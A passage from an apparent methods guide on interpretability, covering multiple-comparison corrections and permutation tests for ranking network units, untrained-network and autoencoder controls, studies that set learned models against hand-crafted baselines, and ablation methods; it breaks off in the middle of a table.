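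*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates the problem on a language model. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had not corrected for the number of regions tested. The 2025 experiment ran an untrained BERT, with random weights, on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several directions in its activations still correlated with the sentences' positive or negative sentiment at the usual 5% significance level. According to the paper, these weak correlations would probably not survive such a correction.

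The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of units. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% across 4,096 units, each unit may exceed the threshold by chance only 0.0012% of the time (0.05/4,096). This puts the threshold at 4.37 standard deviations, which is a rho of 0.14 for 1,000 samples. The table shows what the thresholds for the learned-only target would be if the two ECG comparisons had included a network of this size.

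| Data | Samples | rho needed | AUC needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York ECGs | 451 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Invented example | 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Swedish ECGs | 24,511 | 0.03 | 0.55 |

The correction is too strict when many units are near copies of each other. If the 4,096 units formed 400 groups of copies, a threshold of 0.12 would be enough. The correction can be too lenient for rarely active units, because their scores don't follow a normal curve. A unit that is active on four samples, all learned-only cases, has a rho of 0.16. Four samples drawn at random would all be learned-only cases 0.037% of the time, about thirty times the permitted rate.

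Since a screen only picks candidates for closer tests, a few false leads may be acceptable. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits their expected share to a chosen level, q. It sorts the units by p-value, the chance that an unrelated unit would score at least as far from zero, and keeps the first *k*, where *k* is the largest number for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *k* × q/4,096. With q at 10%, a list of 20 units requires a rho of about 0.11, and on average no more than about two of the 20 would be false leads.

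### Shuffling the outcomes

A permutation test measures how high the top score gets by chance, without assuming normally distributed scores or independent units. The test shuffles the outcomes across samples to break their link to the activations, then rescores every unit and records the largest absolute score. Repeating this many times gives the distribution of top scores expected by chance.

```
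observed = largest |rho| over all units, real outcomes
for b in 1..B:
    shuffle the outcomes across samples
    top[b] = largest |rho| over all units, shuffled outcomes
p = (1 + number of top[b] >= observed) / (B + 1)
```

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains that adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction keeps the error rate at or below the chosen level for any number of shuffles. With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. A unit with a score of 0.24 gets a p-value of 0.001 if none of 999 shuffles produces a top score that high. The 95th percentile of the 999 top scores is also a threshold for the rest of the list.

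The shuffle keeps all of a sample's activations together, so units that nearly duplicate each other still do, and the threshold adjusts for them. The ranks of the activations don't change, so the program computes them only once, and 999 shuffles of 1,000 samples and 4,096 units usually take seconds. Each shuffle must include every choice that could have raised the top score. If someone tried both the mean and the maximum over positions, two targets and five layers, each shuffle must take the largest score over all of these.

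The test guards only against mistaking a chance match for a real association. The unit from the earlier section that tracks the baseline's errors has a rho of 0.21 and would pass easily.

A score that adjusts for a confound should be tested by shuffling within strata. In the earlier example, one class has 130 learned-only cases and the other has 10, and a unit that only detects the class has a rho of 0.35. An ordinary shuffle spreads the 140 cases evenly over both classes, so this unit looks highly significant. Shuffling separately within each class preserves these counts, but the class unit then scores 0.35 in every shuffle. This raises the threshold to at least 0.35, and a useful unit with a rho of 0.24 falls below it. The score therefore has to change as well, for example to the average AUC within the classes, which is 0.5 for the class unit in both the real and the shuffled data.

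Samples from the same recording or document need a different kind of shuffle. Suppose the 1,000 samples are 50 recordings of 20 seconds each, and both the activations and the outcome barely change within a recording. There are then only about 50 independent observations, so an unrelated unit's score has a standard deviation of 0.14 instead of 0.03, and the best of 4,096 unrelated units could easily reach 0.5. Shuffling single seconds would underestimate these chance scores, as shuffling the time steps probably did in the Walrus study. Moving each recording's outcomes as a block avoids this problem, because the activations from one recording are paired with the full sequence of outcomes from another. It also preserves any trend that all recordings share, such as a singer getting louder towards the end, so that trend can't make a unit look significant. With few recordings, there are few distinct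 shuffles, and the test may be unable to reach a small p-value however strong the association is.

### Confirming the top units on new samples

A permutation test can show that a top score is too high to be due to chance, but the score is still an overestimate. A unit usually reaches the top partly because of chance variation in the samples, so its score is usually lower on new samples.

For example, suppose that 20 of the 4,096 units have a true correlation of 0.15 with the target and the others have none. If we rank the units on 500 of the 1,000 samples, chance moves each score by about 0.045, so the highest-scoring of the 20 will reach about 0.23 and the highest-scoring unrelated unit about 0.17. On the other 500 samples, we expect the first to score 0.15 and the second to score around zero. A drop in score therefore doesn't by itself show that a unit is unrelated to the target.

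In the same example, only about 12 of the top 20 units in the ranking set would be among the 20 real ones, and the other eight would be there by luck. Rescoring only the top 20 on the confirmation set, with the sign, pooling and target fixed beforehand, helps separate the two groups. Correcting for 20 tests instead of 4,096 puts the threshold at 0.13. About eight of the 12 real units would pass, and almost none of the unrelated ones would.

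That is fewer than the roughly 13 real units that would pass a Bonferroni threshold on all 1,000 samples. The split is still worthwhile because it gives an unbiased estimate of each score. It also accounts for decisions that can't be put inside a permutation loop, such as changing the target after reading some samples. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, non-independent analyses in neuroscience produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour. Choosing units by their score and then reporting that same score would repeat the mistake.

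A random split protects against selection by luck, but not against confounds present in both halves, such as one hospital's scanner. Confirming the result on another hospital's patients is therefore a harder and more useful test, though a real feature may also score lower there because the patients differ.

Someone who has read the ranking set will usually have a description of the unit in mind, such as "abnormal T waves", and that description needs its own check. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate a common error with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit that detects pets is active on the dogs and the cat. "Animal" fits all three, so checking only the pictures that activate the unit would not show that this description is too broad. "Dog" is too narrow, but it would pass a check of whether the unit is active on every picture that fits the description. A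 better score divides the number of pictures that both activate the unit and fit the description by the number that do either or both. "Pet" then scores 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

To test a unit's description in the screen, someone who doesn't know the activations should mark whether each confirmation sample fits it, including samples that leave the unit inactive. A vague description such as "unusual trace" might fit every top sample and still fail, because it would also fit many samples that don't activate the unit.

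### Comparing with untrained networks

Even in an untrained network, a filter with random weights generally gives larger outputs on a louder recording, so its average activation can correlate with loudness. If loudness also correlates with the learned-only cases, the filter's activation can correlate with them too. The untrained-network control shows how much of a score comes from input properties, such as loudness, that affect activations even without training.

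The random-weights control uses the same samples and outcomes but records activations from a network with the same architecture and random weights. The outcomes must still come from the trained network, because an untrained network's answers would be little better than guesses. Comparing the trained network's top score with those of many random networks gives a p-value, using the same formula as in the permutation test.

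Sellam and colleagues compared a trained English–German translation model with an untrained one of the same design. They correlated each of the 1,000 units in the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, with features such as parts of speech and punctuation. Only the trained model had units with high correlations. But classifiers trained on all 1,000 units detected full stops well in both models, and detected higher-level features such as verb phrases well only in the trained one. An untrained network can therefore hold simple information that a classifier finds but a ranking of single units misses. This makes comparison with an untrained model even more important for a classifier trained on all units to predict learned-only cases than for the ranking.

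Random layers can also help with a task. In *Untrained neural networks can demonstrate memorization-independent abstract reasoning*, Barak and Loewenstein (2024) gave networks visual puzzles in which one property, such as the number or size of shapes, changes steadily over five images. For each puzzle, a network started with random weights, trained on that puzzle for only ten steps, and picked the next image from four options. The networks solved 58% of the puzzles on average, compared with 25% for guessing. Leaving the convolutional layers random made almost no difference (57%), but removing them lowered the score to 48%. Barak and Loewenstein conclude that the random layers already extract features correlated with the relevant property.

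They also found that the ten steps increased the output neuron's correlation with the relevant property and, to a lesser extent, with irrelevant ones. So if the control shows that a unit correlates with abnormal T waves only after training, training probably produced the correlation, but the network may still not need it for the task.

For sparse features, the usual quality measures can miss the difference between trained and random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature and used it to tell words that activate the feature from words that don't. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, these descriptions worked about equally well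 for the trained and random networks. In smaller models, the random networks scored lower.

The features themselves did differ in later layers, where those in the trained models became less tied to single words, while those in the random models mostly kept responding to one word or a few. A top feature with a clear description might therefore only detect particular words. Its description may be correct and its score real, but a network that had learned nothing could have produced the same feature. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing with random networks. Their measure of how widely a feature's activation is spread over different words would be a useful column to add to a ranking of sparse features.

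Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version the feature directions stayed at their random starting values, and in another they could move only slightly. The best of these restricted versions came close to ordinary autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on predicting concepts from a few features (0.69 against 0.72). A screen of sparse features should therefore include a run with a restricted autoencoder. If its top features score as high as the ordinary autoencoder's, the ranking is not evidence that training found special directions.

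Korznikov and colleagues also tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all from the most common. The autoencoder may well miss an ignored feature that occurs in few samples, and no control run on the ranking would reveal this.

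How much of the network to randomise depends on the question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes probes that predicted places' latitude and longitude from a Pythia model's activations for their names. The word embeddings, the learned numbers that represent each word at the input, already explained about 45% of the variance. When the embeddings were kept and all later layers were randomised, the last layer still explained about 38%. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, though the difference was statistically clear by the last layers. Comparing the trained layers with random guessing would have made them appear to add information that was already in the embeddings.

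In another of the paper's experiments, probes on every layer of trained BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Trained BERT may still use sentiment. When a random network matches a unit's score, the control shows only that training need not have created the association. The property may be easy to read from the input and still be exactly what the baseline leaves out. For an ECG network, matching scores would be a reason to look for a simple measurement, such as the average size of the T wave, to add directly to the baseline.

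### Repeating the training

A network's training usually starts from random weights, so a different random seed gives a different network. If the explanation drawn from the ranking holds for only one seed, it reflects chance in that training run.

Unit numbers can't be compared across runs. Swapping two units in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged, so unit 150 in one network need not correspond to unit 150 in another. One way to match units is to run both networks on the same samples and pair each unit with the one in the other network whose activation correlates best with its own. Another way is to compare the samples that activate each unit most. Out of 1,000 samples, the top 50 for two unrelated units will have 2.5 in common on average, so an overlap of 30 is clear evidence of a match.

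In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers of the same design from different seeds. Their accuracies ranged only from 58.65% to 58.84%, but their units differed. When each first-layer unit was paired with its best match in another network, the correlation was near 1 for some units and only about 0.3 for others. Agreement was highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth of the five convolutional layers. Matching by mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, gave similar results.

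These results come from four networks of one early design, so we can't infer from them how often units recur in current models. Korznikov and colleagues list high sensitivity to the random starting point among the known problems with sparse features.

A top unit with no counterpart in the second network isn't necessarily a fluke. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might represent faces with six units and another with five, leaving one of the six without a partner. So it is worth checking whether a few units in the second network together predict the unmatched one. They used a sparse regression for this, which keeps only a few units as predictors. Its predictions should again be judged on held-out samples.

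Each new network has its own learned-only cases, since networks with equal accuracy can still fail on different samples. With five networks, one can use the cases that at least four of them get right and the baseline gets wrong, which include fewer lucky successes. If the top-ranked units in each network then respond to the same samples, the association is unlikely to depend on one seed, though it could still come from a confound in the shared training data.

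None of these controls shows that a unit causes the network's successes. Suppose we add a unit to the trained network that copies the activation of the top-ranked unit but has outgoing weights of zero. The copy would have the same score, pass the same shuffle tests, hold up equally well on new samples and have the same matches in other networks, even though removing it would not change any of the network's answers.

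## Studies that set learned models against hand-crafted ones

Several studies have looked for features that a learned model uses and an expert model lacks, most of them without scoring any units. The researchers isolate the cases on which the two models differ, look for a feature that explains them, and add it to the expert model as a formula. They then measure the share of the gap that the feature closes, using the same calculation as for the flexible model earlier, ideally on data not used to find the feature.

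### Nine games that only a decision tree predicted

*Predicting and Understanding Initial Play* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2017) studies how people play a game the first time they see it. Two players each choose one of three actions, and the pair of choices sets the payoffs. The task was to predict the most popular action in each of 86 such games from earlier experiments. The baseline, called level-1, assumes that people pick the action with the highest average payoff against an opponent who chooses at random. It was right in 72% of the games. A decision tree, which learns a sequence of yes/no questions about the actions, was right in 77%. Small neural networks did no better than the tree, so the learned model here is the tree, which has no network units to rank.

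In nine games, the tree was right and the level-1 rule was wrong. Fudenberg and Liang read all nine and noticed that people had preferred an action with a slightly lower average payoff but less variation. In one game, the level-1 action paid 43, 91 or 11, an average of 48.3, and another action paid 47, 51 or 28, an average of 42. In that game, 30% of players chose the first action and 51% chose the second. This looks like risk aversion, so Fudenberg and Liang raised every payoff to a power α before averaging. With α below 1, very large payoffs count for less. The best value of α was 0.625, which raised accuracy to 79%.

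Recalculating from the published payoffs, with α at 0.625, shows that the new rule gets only six of the nine games right. Adding those six would take the level-1 rule from 62 to 68 out of 86, or 79%, so they may account for the whole improvement. The game described above isn't among them, because the rule would need an α below about 0.45 to get it right.

In the remaining two games, no positive α helps. In one, most people chose an action that paid 0, 90 or 10 over one that paid 100, 0 or 20. The second action's best and middle payoffs are higher and its worst is the same, so caution can't explain the choice. But if both players choose the first action, both get 90, and neither can gain by switching alone. The other game has the same kind of outcome. Reading the cases produced one good feature, but it also grouped these two games with the others when they probably belong to a different feature.

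Fudenberg and Liang found that other feature later, with new data. They first collected play in 200 games with random payoffs. The level-1 rule was right in 87% of them, the rule with α in 92%, and a newly trained tree in 86%. The feature therefore improved the baseline even on games where the learned model no longer beat it. They then used an algorithm to pick 200 games in which the rule with α would probably fail. It was right in only 38% of these, while a tree trained on them reached 67%. A very small version of that tree suggested a second rule, which predicts the equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither player would change alone) that both players prefer to all other equilibria. This rule was right in 65% of the games.

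Of the 486 games, both rules were right in 155, only the rule with α in 175, only the equilibrium rule in 115, and neither in 41. Always picking the better rule for each game would give an accuracy of 92%, compared with 68% for the rule with α alone and 56% for the equilibrium rule alone. Fudenberg and Liang trained a model to make that pick, and the combination did better than either rule.

### Comparing the baseline with the network instead of the data

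With millions of cases, nobody can read all of a baseline's errors, and the largest ones may be misleading. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) uses 15.2 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should hit. Each of these decisions was between two groups of pedestrians. The paper's baseline gives every type of person or animal a value, adds up the values on each side, and subtracts penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. It predicted 75.6% of the decisions, and a neural network given the same information predicted 76.8%.

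Let f(x) be the true tendency of people facing dilemma x, g(x) the baseline's prediction, and y what people did in the data, which is f(x) plus noise with variance σ². The baseline's average squared error is then

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ².

Only the first term says anything about what the baseline lacks. The more distinct dilemmas there are, the more the very largest errors consist of noise. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the baseline with the network's prediction f̂ instead of with y. This works better if the network's own errors add less than the noise does, that is, if

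E[2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)²] < σ².

The left side tends to shrink as the network gets more training data. In practice nobody knows f, so Agrawal and colleagues took the network's higher accuracy as a sign that they had enough data.

The baseline's largest error was on a dilemma in which, according to the data, 99.4% of 649 participants had let the car kill four people to save a dog and three cats. The baseline predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. Agrawal and colleagues looked up 44 similar dilemmas, and in every one of them between 11.3% and 25.5% of participants had sacrificed the humans, so the 99.4% figure was almost certainly a fault in the data. A screen would count such a case as one that both models get wrong, so it would not enter the learned-only group.

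The largest disagreements with the network were more useful. In many of them, a car was heading for a person crossing illegally and could swerve into an animal crossing legally. The baseline's two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between the person and the animal. In one such dilemma, the baseline predicted that 70% of respondents would let the person die, while the network predicted 27% and the true figure was 30%. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that favours humans over animals, along with five similar contrasts such as young against old. Accuracy rose to 76.0%, closing a third of the gap. After three more rounds, it reached 76.8% and matched the network. The AUC rose from 0.814 to 0.830, closing 84% of the gap to the network's 0.833.

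Repeatedly fitting a model to one dataset can produce features that don't hold in other data. To guard against this, Agrawal and colleagues preregistered predictions and tested them in three new experiments. The improved model included an exception for criminals, because people seemed less willing to protect them from the car than other humans. In the first new experiment, participants saved a criminal over a dog 11% to 28% less often than they saved other people over a dog, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant. The second experiment tested whether people excuse children who cross illegally, but less so when an adult is with them. Three of the four expected differences were significant. The third tested how people judge pedestrians when there is no crossing signal, and all four expected differences were significant.

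### Searching a list of formulas

Particle physicists have many candidate features, which makes an automatic search possible. *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space* (Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson, 2020) used simulated jets, the sprays of particles that a detector records after a collision, and trained networks to distinguish jets from W bosons from those that start with an ordinary quark or gluon. A convolutional network using 32-by-32 images of the energy reached an AUC of 0.9531. A smaller network that combined six variables from the physics literature reached 0.9504. The gap of 0.0027 is small, but about nine times its uncertainty.

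Here the AUC is the share of pairs, each containing one W jet and one ordinary jet, that a model orders correctly. A pair can have the same four outcomes as a sample in a screen, so the gap in AUC is again the learned-only share minus the baseline-only share. The two models ordered 2.9% of the pairs differently. Since the gap is 0.27 points, only the network was right on about 1.6% of all pairs, and only the baseline on about 1.3%. The network was thus right in only about 55% of the disagreements.

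Faucett and colleagues took the pairs that the two models ordered differently and scored 7,545 formulas by how often each one ordered them as the network did, whether or not the network was right. The best formula agreed with it on 62% of these pairs:

Σ z_a² z_b² z_c² z_d² √(θ_ab θ_bc θ_ac θ_ad).

The sum runs over all choices of four cells in the image. Each z is a cell's share of the jet's momentum, and each θ is the angle between two cells. The squares give more weight to energetic cells. A term is zero if any two of a, b and c are the same cell, so the sum is nonzero only when the jet has energy in at least three directions. The formula measures how far a jet departs from the two-prong shape typical of W jets.

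With this seventh variable, the baseline's AUC rose to 0.9528, which closes 89% of the gap. The remainder is within the uncertainty. A very different formula, third on the list, did almost as well. It counts the cells that contain any energy, and it raised the AUC to 0.9525. Faucett and colleagues tentatively suggest that the first formula improves the description of W jets, while the count improves that of the other jets. Most of the top formulas scored so closely that their exact order means little.

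They also tested whether the search needed the network. They started with only a jet's mass and momentum, which gave an AUC of 0.912, and repeatedly added the formula that agreed best with the network on the pairs that the network and the current model ordered differently. After seven formulas, the AUC was 0.9528. A second search, which used the true labels instead and concentrated on the pairs that the current model got wrong, never rose above 0.951. Some W jets look just like ordinary ones, so no classifier can order those pairs correctly, and a search that concentrates on errors increasingly focuses on them. The learned-only target in a screen avoids this problem, as the first search did, because it leaves out everything that the learned model also gets wrong.

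A failed search could mean that the list lacks the right formula or that the right answer is a combination of formulas. To test how much the whole list could achieve, Faucett and colleagues trained one flexible network on 486 of the formulas plus mass and momentum. It reached 0.9535, so the formulas together contain enough information to match the image network. Agrawal and colleagues computed a different kind of ceiling, the accuracy of always predicting the most common answer to each dilemma, which was 80.4%. That figure is somewhat optimistic because the most common answers were taken from the same data they were used to predict, but it suggests that their network too might have missed some regularities.

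### A statistic taken from a network's filters

Ribli, Pataki and Csabai (2018), in *An improved cosmological parameter inference scheme motivated by deep learning*, came closest to studying a network's units. Matter between us and distant galaxies bends their light slightly, and astronomers use the distortions to map where the matter lies. The task was to use simulated maps of this kind to estimate the density of matter in the universe and how strongly it clumps. The standard baseline counts the peaks of each height in a map. Its typical errors were 0.0112 for density and 0.0228 for clumping, compared with 0.0055 and 0.0135 for a convolutional network.

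Ribli and colleagues looked at the filters in the first layer of such a network. One of them closely resembled a known formula, the discrete Laplace operator. In its simplest form it computes, apart from the sign,

4 × (value of a pixel − mean of its four neighbours).

At a peak, this measures steepness. Suppose two peaks have a height of 1.0, but the neighbouring pixels average 0.9 around one and 0.5 around the other. Their steepness is 0.4 and 2.0 respectively, but counting peaks by height would treat them the same. Another filter resembled the Roberts cross, a simple way to compute how fast values change between pixels.

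The new method counts peaks by steepness instead of height. With the Roberts cross, its errors were 0.0043 and 0.0097, smaller than the network's. Because the new method beats the network, something other than the shared feature must contribute to its accuracy. Ribli and colleagues point to its use of histograms and a likelihood calculation, which a convolutional network can't perform explicitly. The results therefore don't establish their conclusion that the filters were responsible for the network's accuracy. The filters also came from a second network, which they trained on coarser maps and with larger filters to make the filters easier to read.

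The advantage was much smaller under realistic conditions. The learned filters came from maps without noise and worked poorly on noisy ones, so Ribli and colleagues switched to Sobel filters, which estimate steepness over a larger area. At a noise level comparable to surveys then running, steepness reduced the errors by 31% and 12%, compared with 62% and 57% on the clean maps. *The Weak Lensing Peak Statistics in the Mocks by the inverse-Gaussianization Method* (2020) adds that measured steepness depends on the pixel size and the amount of smoothing. Someone applying the feature to real data has to choose both.

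Recognising a known operator in a grid of weights takes some luck. *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations* (2021) partly automates this step by extracting a small set of wavelet filters from a network. These filters then replace the Laplace filter in the same peak count.

### What a closed gap is evidence for

The table shows the four studies on the common scale. The lensing study's scores are errors, so lower is better, but the calculation is the same.

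| Study and measure | Baseline | Learned model | Baseline with feature | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Liang, accuracy | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 140% |
| Agrawal and colleagues, accuracy after one round | 0.756 | 0.768 | 0.760 | 33% |
| Agrawal and colleagues, accuracy after four rounds | 0.756 | 0.768 | 0.768 | 100% |
| Faucett and colleagues, AUC | 0.9504 | 0.9531 | 0.9528 | 89% |
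| Ribli and colleagues, error for density | 0.0112 | 0.0055 | 0.0043 | 121% |
| Ribli and colleagues, error for clumping | 0.0228 | 0.0135 | 0.0097 | 141% |

The percentages are imprecise. In the laboratory games, the whole gap is about four games, and the accuracies of the tree and the new rule each have a standard error of four percentage points. Ribli and colleagues also replaced height with steepness instead of using both, though the two are strongly correlated.

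If adding a feature to the baseline closes its gap with the learned model, that is strong evidence that the feature is useful, because the baseline is simple enough that we know what changed. This requires retraining the baseline in the same way with and without the feature. Faucett and colleagues had already used a neural network to combine the six old variables before they added the seventh, so the gain can't come from a more flexible way of combining them. It could have if they had compared the seven-variable network with a set of fixed thresholds. Testing on new data matters as much here as it does for the top units of a screen, so the random games and the registered experiments are stronger evidence than the first improvement on the original data.

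It is much weaker evidence that the learned model uses the feature. Fudenberg and Liang's tree can't have used theirs. It received yes/no properties of each action and a count of those properties, but not the payoffs, so it couldn't raise them to a power. One of the properties was whether an action has the best worst-case payoff. In eight of the nine games, the most popular action had that property, and in the ninth all three actions tied at zero. The tree may well have relied on that property instead. Caution about risk and a good worst case often favour the same action, so either could improve the baseline.

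In the jet study, the baseline and the network ordered 97.1% of the pairs in the same way, both before and after Faucett and colleagues added the new formula. The formula brought the baseline up to the network's accuracy without making the two agree more often. Faucett and colleagues accept that the network has information the formula doesn't capture.

In the invented example, this can happen if a new feature corrects 60 of the 140 learned-only cases and 40 of the 60 that both models got wrong, without introducing new errors. The improved baseline then gets as many samples right as the learned model, but 80 learned-only cases remain, and the baseline-only cases have doubled from 40 to 80. The feature therefore explains at most 60 of the original 140 learned-only cases. The share of those 140 that the improved baseline gets right, here 43%, is worth reporting along with the share of the gap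 closed.

Agrawal and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, giving the six contrasts to the network as extra inputs. This helped when there was little training data but made almost no difference when there was a lot, which suggests that with enough data the network could learn the contrasts itself. If a feature closes the baseline's gap and also improves the learned model, the learned model was probably missing at least part of that feature, which is a reason to look for another explanation of the gap.

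### Different features and equal accuracy

Some studies compare learned and hand-crafted features without testing whether the differences improve accuracy. For the muscle signals mentioned at the start, Côté-Allard and colleagues compared a gesture network with 79 hand-crafted features. Many of those features measure signal strength, but the network tended not to use the electrode with the strongest signal. Its early layers also separated the gestures using different information from the hand-crafted features. The positions of the weaker signals are therefore a reasonable place to look for a feature that the hand-crafted set lacks. Testing this would require writing a formula for those positions and adding it to a classifier that uses the 79 features.

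In audio, Slizovskaia and colleagues instead looked for units that resemble hand-crafted features. Besides the loudness neuron, they found a unit in a second network that corresponds to onset rate, which is how often new notes begin. If the baseline already uses onset rate, this match rules out the unit as a candidate for explaining the network's advantage.

A learned model's features can also differ from hand-crafted ones without giving it an advantage. Pinto and Paquette (2025), in *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, studied students who get through algebra software by guessing or by extracting answers from its hints. An earlier team had worked with an expert to write 13 patterns for this behaviour. In one, a student clicks through to the last hint, enters a wrong answer, and then enters a similar wrong answer. Pinto and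 Paquette trained a convolutional network whose filters have the same form as these patterns. Extra terms in the training objective pushed every weight towards 0 or 1, and a filter matches only if all the properties it marks are present, so the filters can be read without ranking or guesswork.

The final model had 132 such filters, and none matched an expert pattern. On average, a filter differed from an expert pattern in 13.5 entries, and only three pairs were at all close. The filters were also much more specific, averaging 12 conditions, while expert patterns of the same length averaged about five. Yet the two models did about equally well on test data. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the correct labels beyond chance, was 0.319 for the network and 0.330 for the expert model. The network gave fewer false alarms for each correct detection, but it found 42% of the cases, while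 the expert model found 53%. The unfamiliar filters are not necessarily new discoveries, since many may be narrow special cases of what the expert described in general terms. Pinto and Paquette suspect that their constraints were too tight, because training kept arriving at the same few filters.

Even a real gap in accuracy can mislead, because either model may owe its successes to an artefact. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two photograph classifiers that both had excellent test scores. The more traditional one used Fisher vectors, a standard way to summarise many small image measurements in one list of numbers, and it relied on a source tag to recognise horses. The deep network relied on padded borders to recognise airplanes. If the pair were screened for pictures that only one model classifies correctly, horses with a tag could turn up as baseline-only cases and airplanes with blue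 borders as learned-only ones. Someone might then add a "plain blue border" feature to the Fisher-vector model and see the gap shrink on test pictures from the same collection, even though the feature would be useless on photographs with other borders.

Lapuschkin and colleagues exposed the borders by grouping cases. For each picture, they computed a map of how much each pixel contributed to the decision, then sorted the maps into groups of similar ones. The maps for the Fisher-vector model's horse pictures fell into four groups: the horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. Grouping the learned-only cases like this before reading them should make it easier to notice two explanations mixed together, as in the nine games.

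### What a ranking of units could add

So far, these studies have produced more useful results than unit rankings have. They found explicit formulas, several of which held up on new data. But each method of finding formulas has limits, and ranking units could help with some of those limits.

Fudenberg and Liang could read all nine of their cases, and the payoffs fit on one page, but the Swedish ECG comparison has 598 learned-only cases with twelve leads each. A high-ranking unit would pick out a subset of these cases that have something in common, at least for the network, and a cardiologist could start with the 20 that activate it most.

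The formula search can find the right formula only if it is already on the list of candidates. Without such a list, researchers can still plot a unit's activation and try to describe it. With a list, the two methods work well together. Faucett and colleagues compared the formulas with the network's final output, and several were nearly tied. Comparing them with the activations of the highest-ranked units might separate the cell count from the four-cell formula, if one closely follows a unit and the other doesn't. This would also connect the formula to something inside the network, though not yet to the network's decisions.

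Ribli and colleagues picked the most characteristic filters by eye. A ranking could have shown whether those filters were especially active on the maps where the network did much better than the peak count. Because the task is to estimate a number, the ranking's target would be the baseline's absolute error minus the network's, instead of relative accuracy. Their approach also depended on the filters being in the first layer, where the weights act directly on pixels and can be read as a formula. Units in later layers can't be read this way, so one can only study what activates them.

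Researchers can also test a unit's activation the same way they test a formula. Suppose that in the invented example, the baseline reaches 86% on new samples when retrained with one unit's activation, and 85% when retrained with a written description of that unit. The activation closes 60% of the gap and the description 50%, so the description captures most of the unit's contribution. If the description reached only 81%, it would be wrong or incomplete, even if it seemed to fit the top samples well. The comparison is most informative for early and middle layers, because adding a unit that merely reflects the network's answer would close most of the gap without revealing any feature.

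## Experiments that change the units or the input

To find out what the network relies on, one has to change a unit's activation, or the part of the input the unit seems to respond to, and run the network again. A unit's high rank is not enough to show this, and neither is a formula that closes the baseline's gap.

### Ways to replace an activation

An ablation can replace a unit's output with zero or another value, and the choice matters because later layers have adapted to the values the unit normally produces.

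Zero ablation, which sets a unit's output to zero, is the simplest method. Zero is a normal value for a unit that is usually inactive. But if a unit's output always lies between 9 and 11, the later layers never received a zero from it in training, and *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that such an unusual value can act as a strong signal of its own. The large activations in LLaMA2-7B are an extreme case, since the model depends on them having their usual values.

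Mean ablation replaces a unit's activation with its average over a reference set. *Circuit Breaking* argues for this on the grounds that the mean would be the best general estimate of the unit's value if the later layers couldn't see it. But the mean may be a value the unit never produces. Suppose a unit outputs 5 on 100 of 1,000 samples and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 0.5. Zero ablation changes the activation only on the 100 active samples, while mean ablation lowers it by 4.5 on those and raises it by 0.5 on the other 900. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes using the unit's most common value instead, which is 0 in this example.

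Resampling ablation replaces a unit's activation with its activation on another sample, drawn at random. The unit does produce this value, though it may fit badly with the activations around it. Results vary between draws, so it is best to average over several runs. When ablating 20 units together, it makes sense to take all 20 values from the same donor sample, so that they at least fit each other. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead searches for the constant that harms the network least, so any remaining damage can't come from an unlucky choice of constant.

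Neither setting units to zero nor setting them to their mean always does less damage. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed growing numbers of units from image classifiers and found that setting them to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. People who study language models usually expect the opposite. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that every part of such a model reads from and writes to one shared stream of numbers, so zeroing even an irrelevant part can disturb later parts that matter. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with means to check that its findings don't depend on the ablation method, and the same check is worth making after a screen.

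Activation patching replaces a unit's activation with its value from another sample, chosen for comparison. For example, one could record the top unit's activation on an ECG with an occlusion that the network detects, insert it while the network processes an ECG with a similar occlusion that it misses, and see whether the answer changes. Patching in this direction tests whether the unit's information is enough to correct the answer, given everything else in the second ECG, whereas ablation tests whether the network needs that information.

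### Accuracy lost on each kind of case

Ablating a unit of the network doesn't affect the baseline. A sample can therefore move only between "both right" and "baseline only", or between "learned only" and "both wrong". Any fall in the network's accuracy shrinks the accuracy gap by the same amount, so a smaller gap is no evidence that the ablated units produced the advantage.

In the invented example, suppose we ablate the 20 top-ranked units and, for comparison, many random sets of 20 units from the same layers. The random units should be active about as often and as strongly as the top ones, because zeroing units that are nearly always inactive would change very little.

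| | Before | Top 20 units ablated | 20 random units ablated (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 760 | 698 | 698 |
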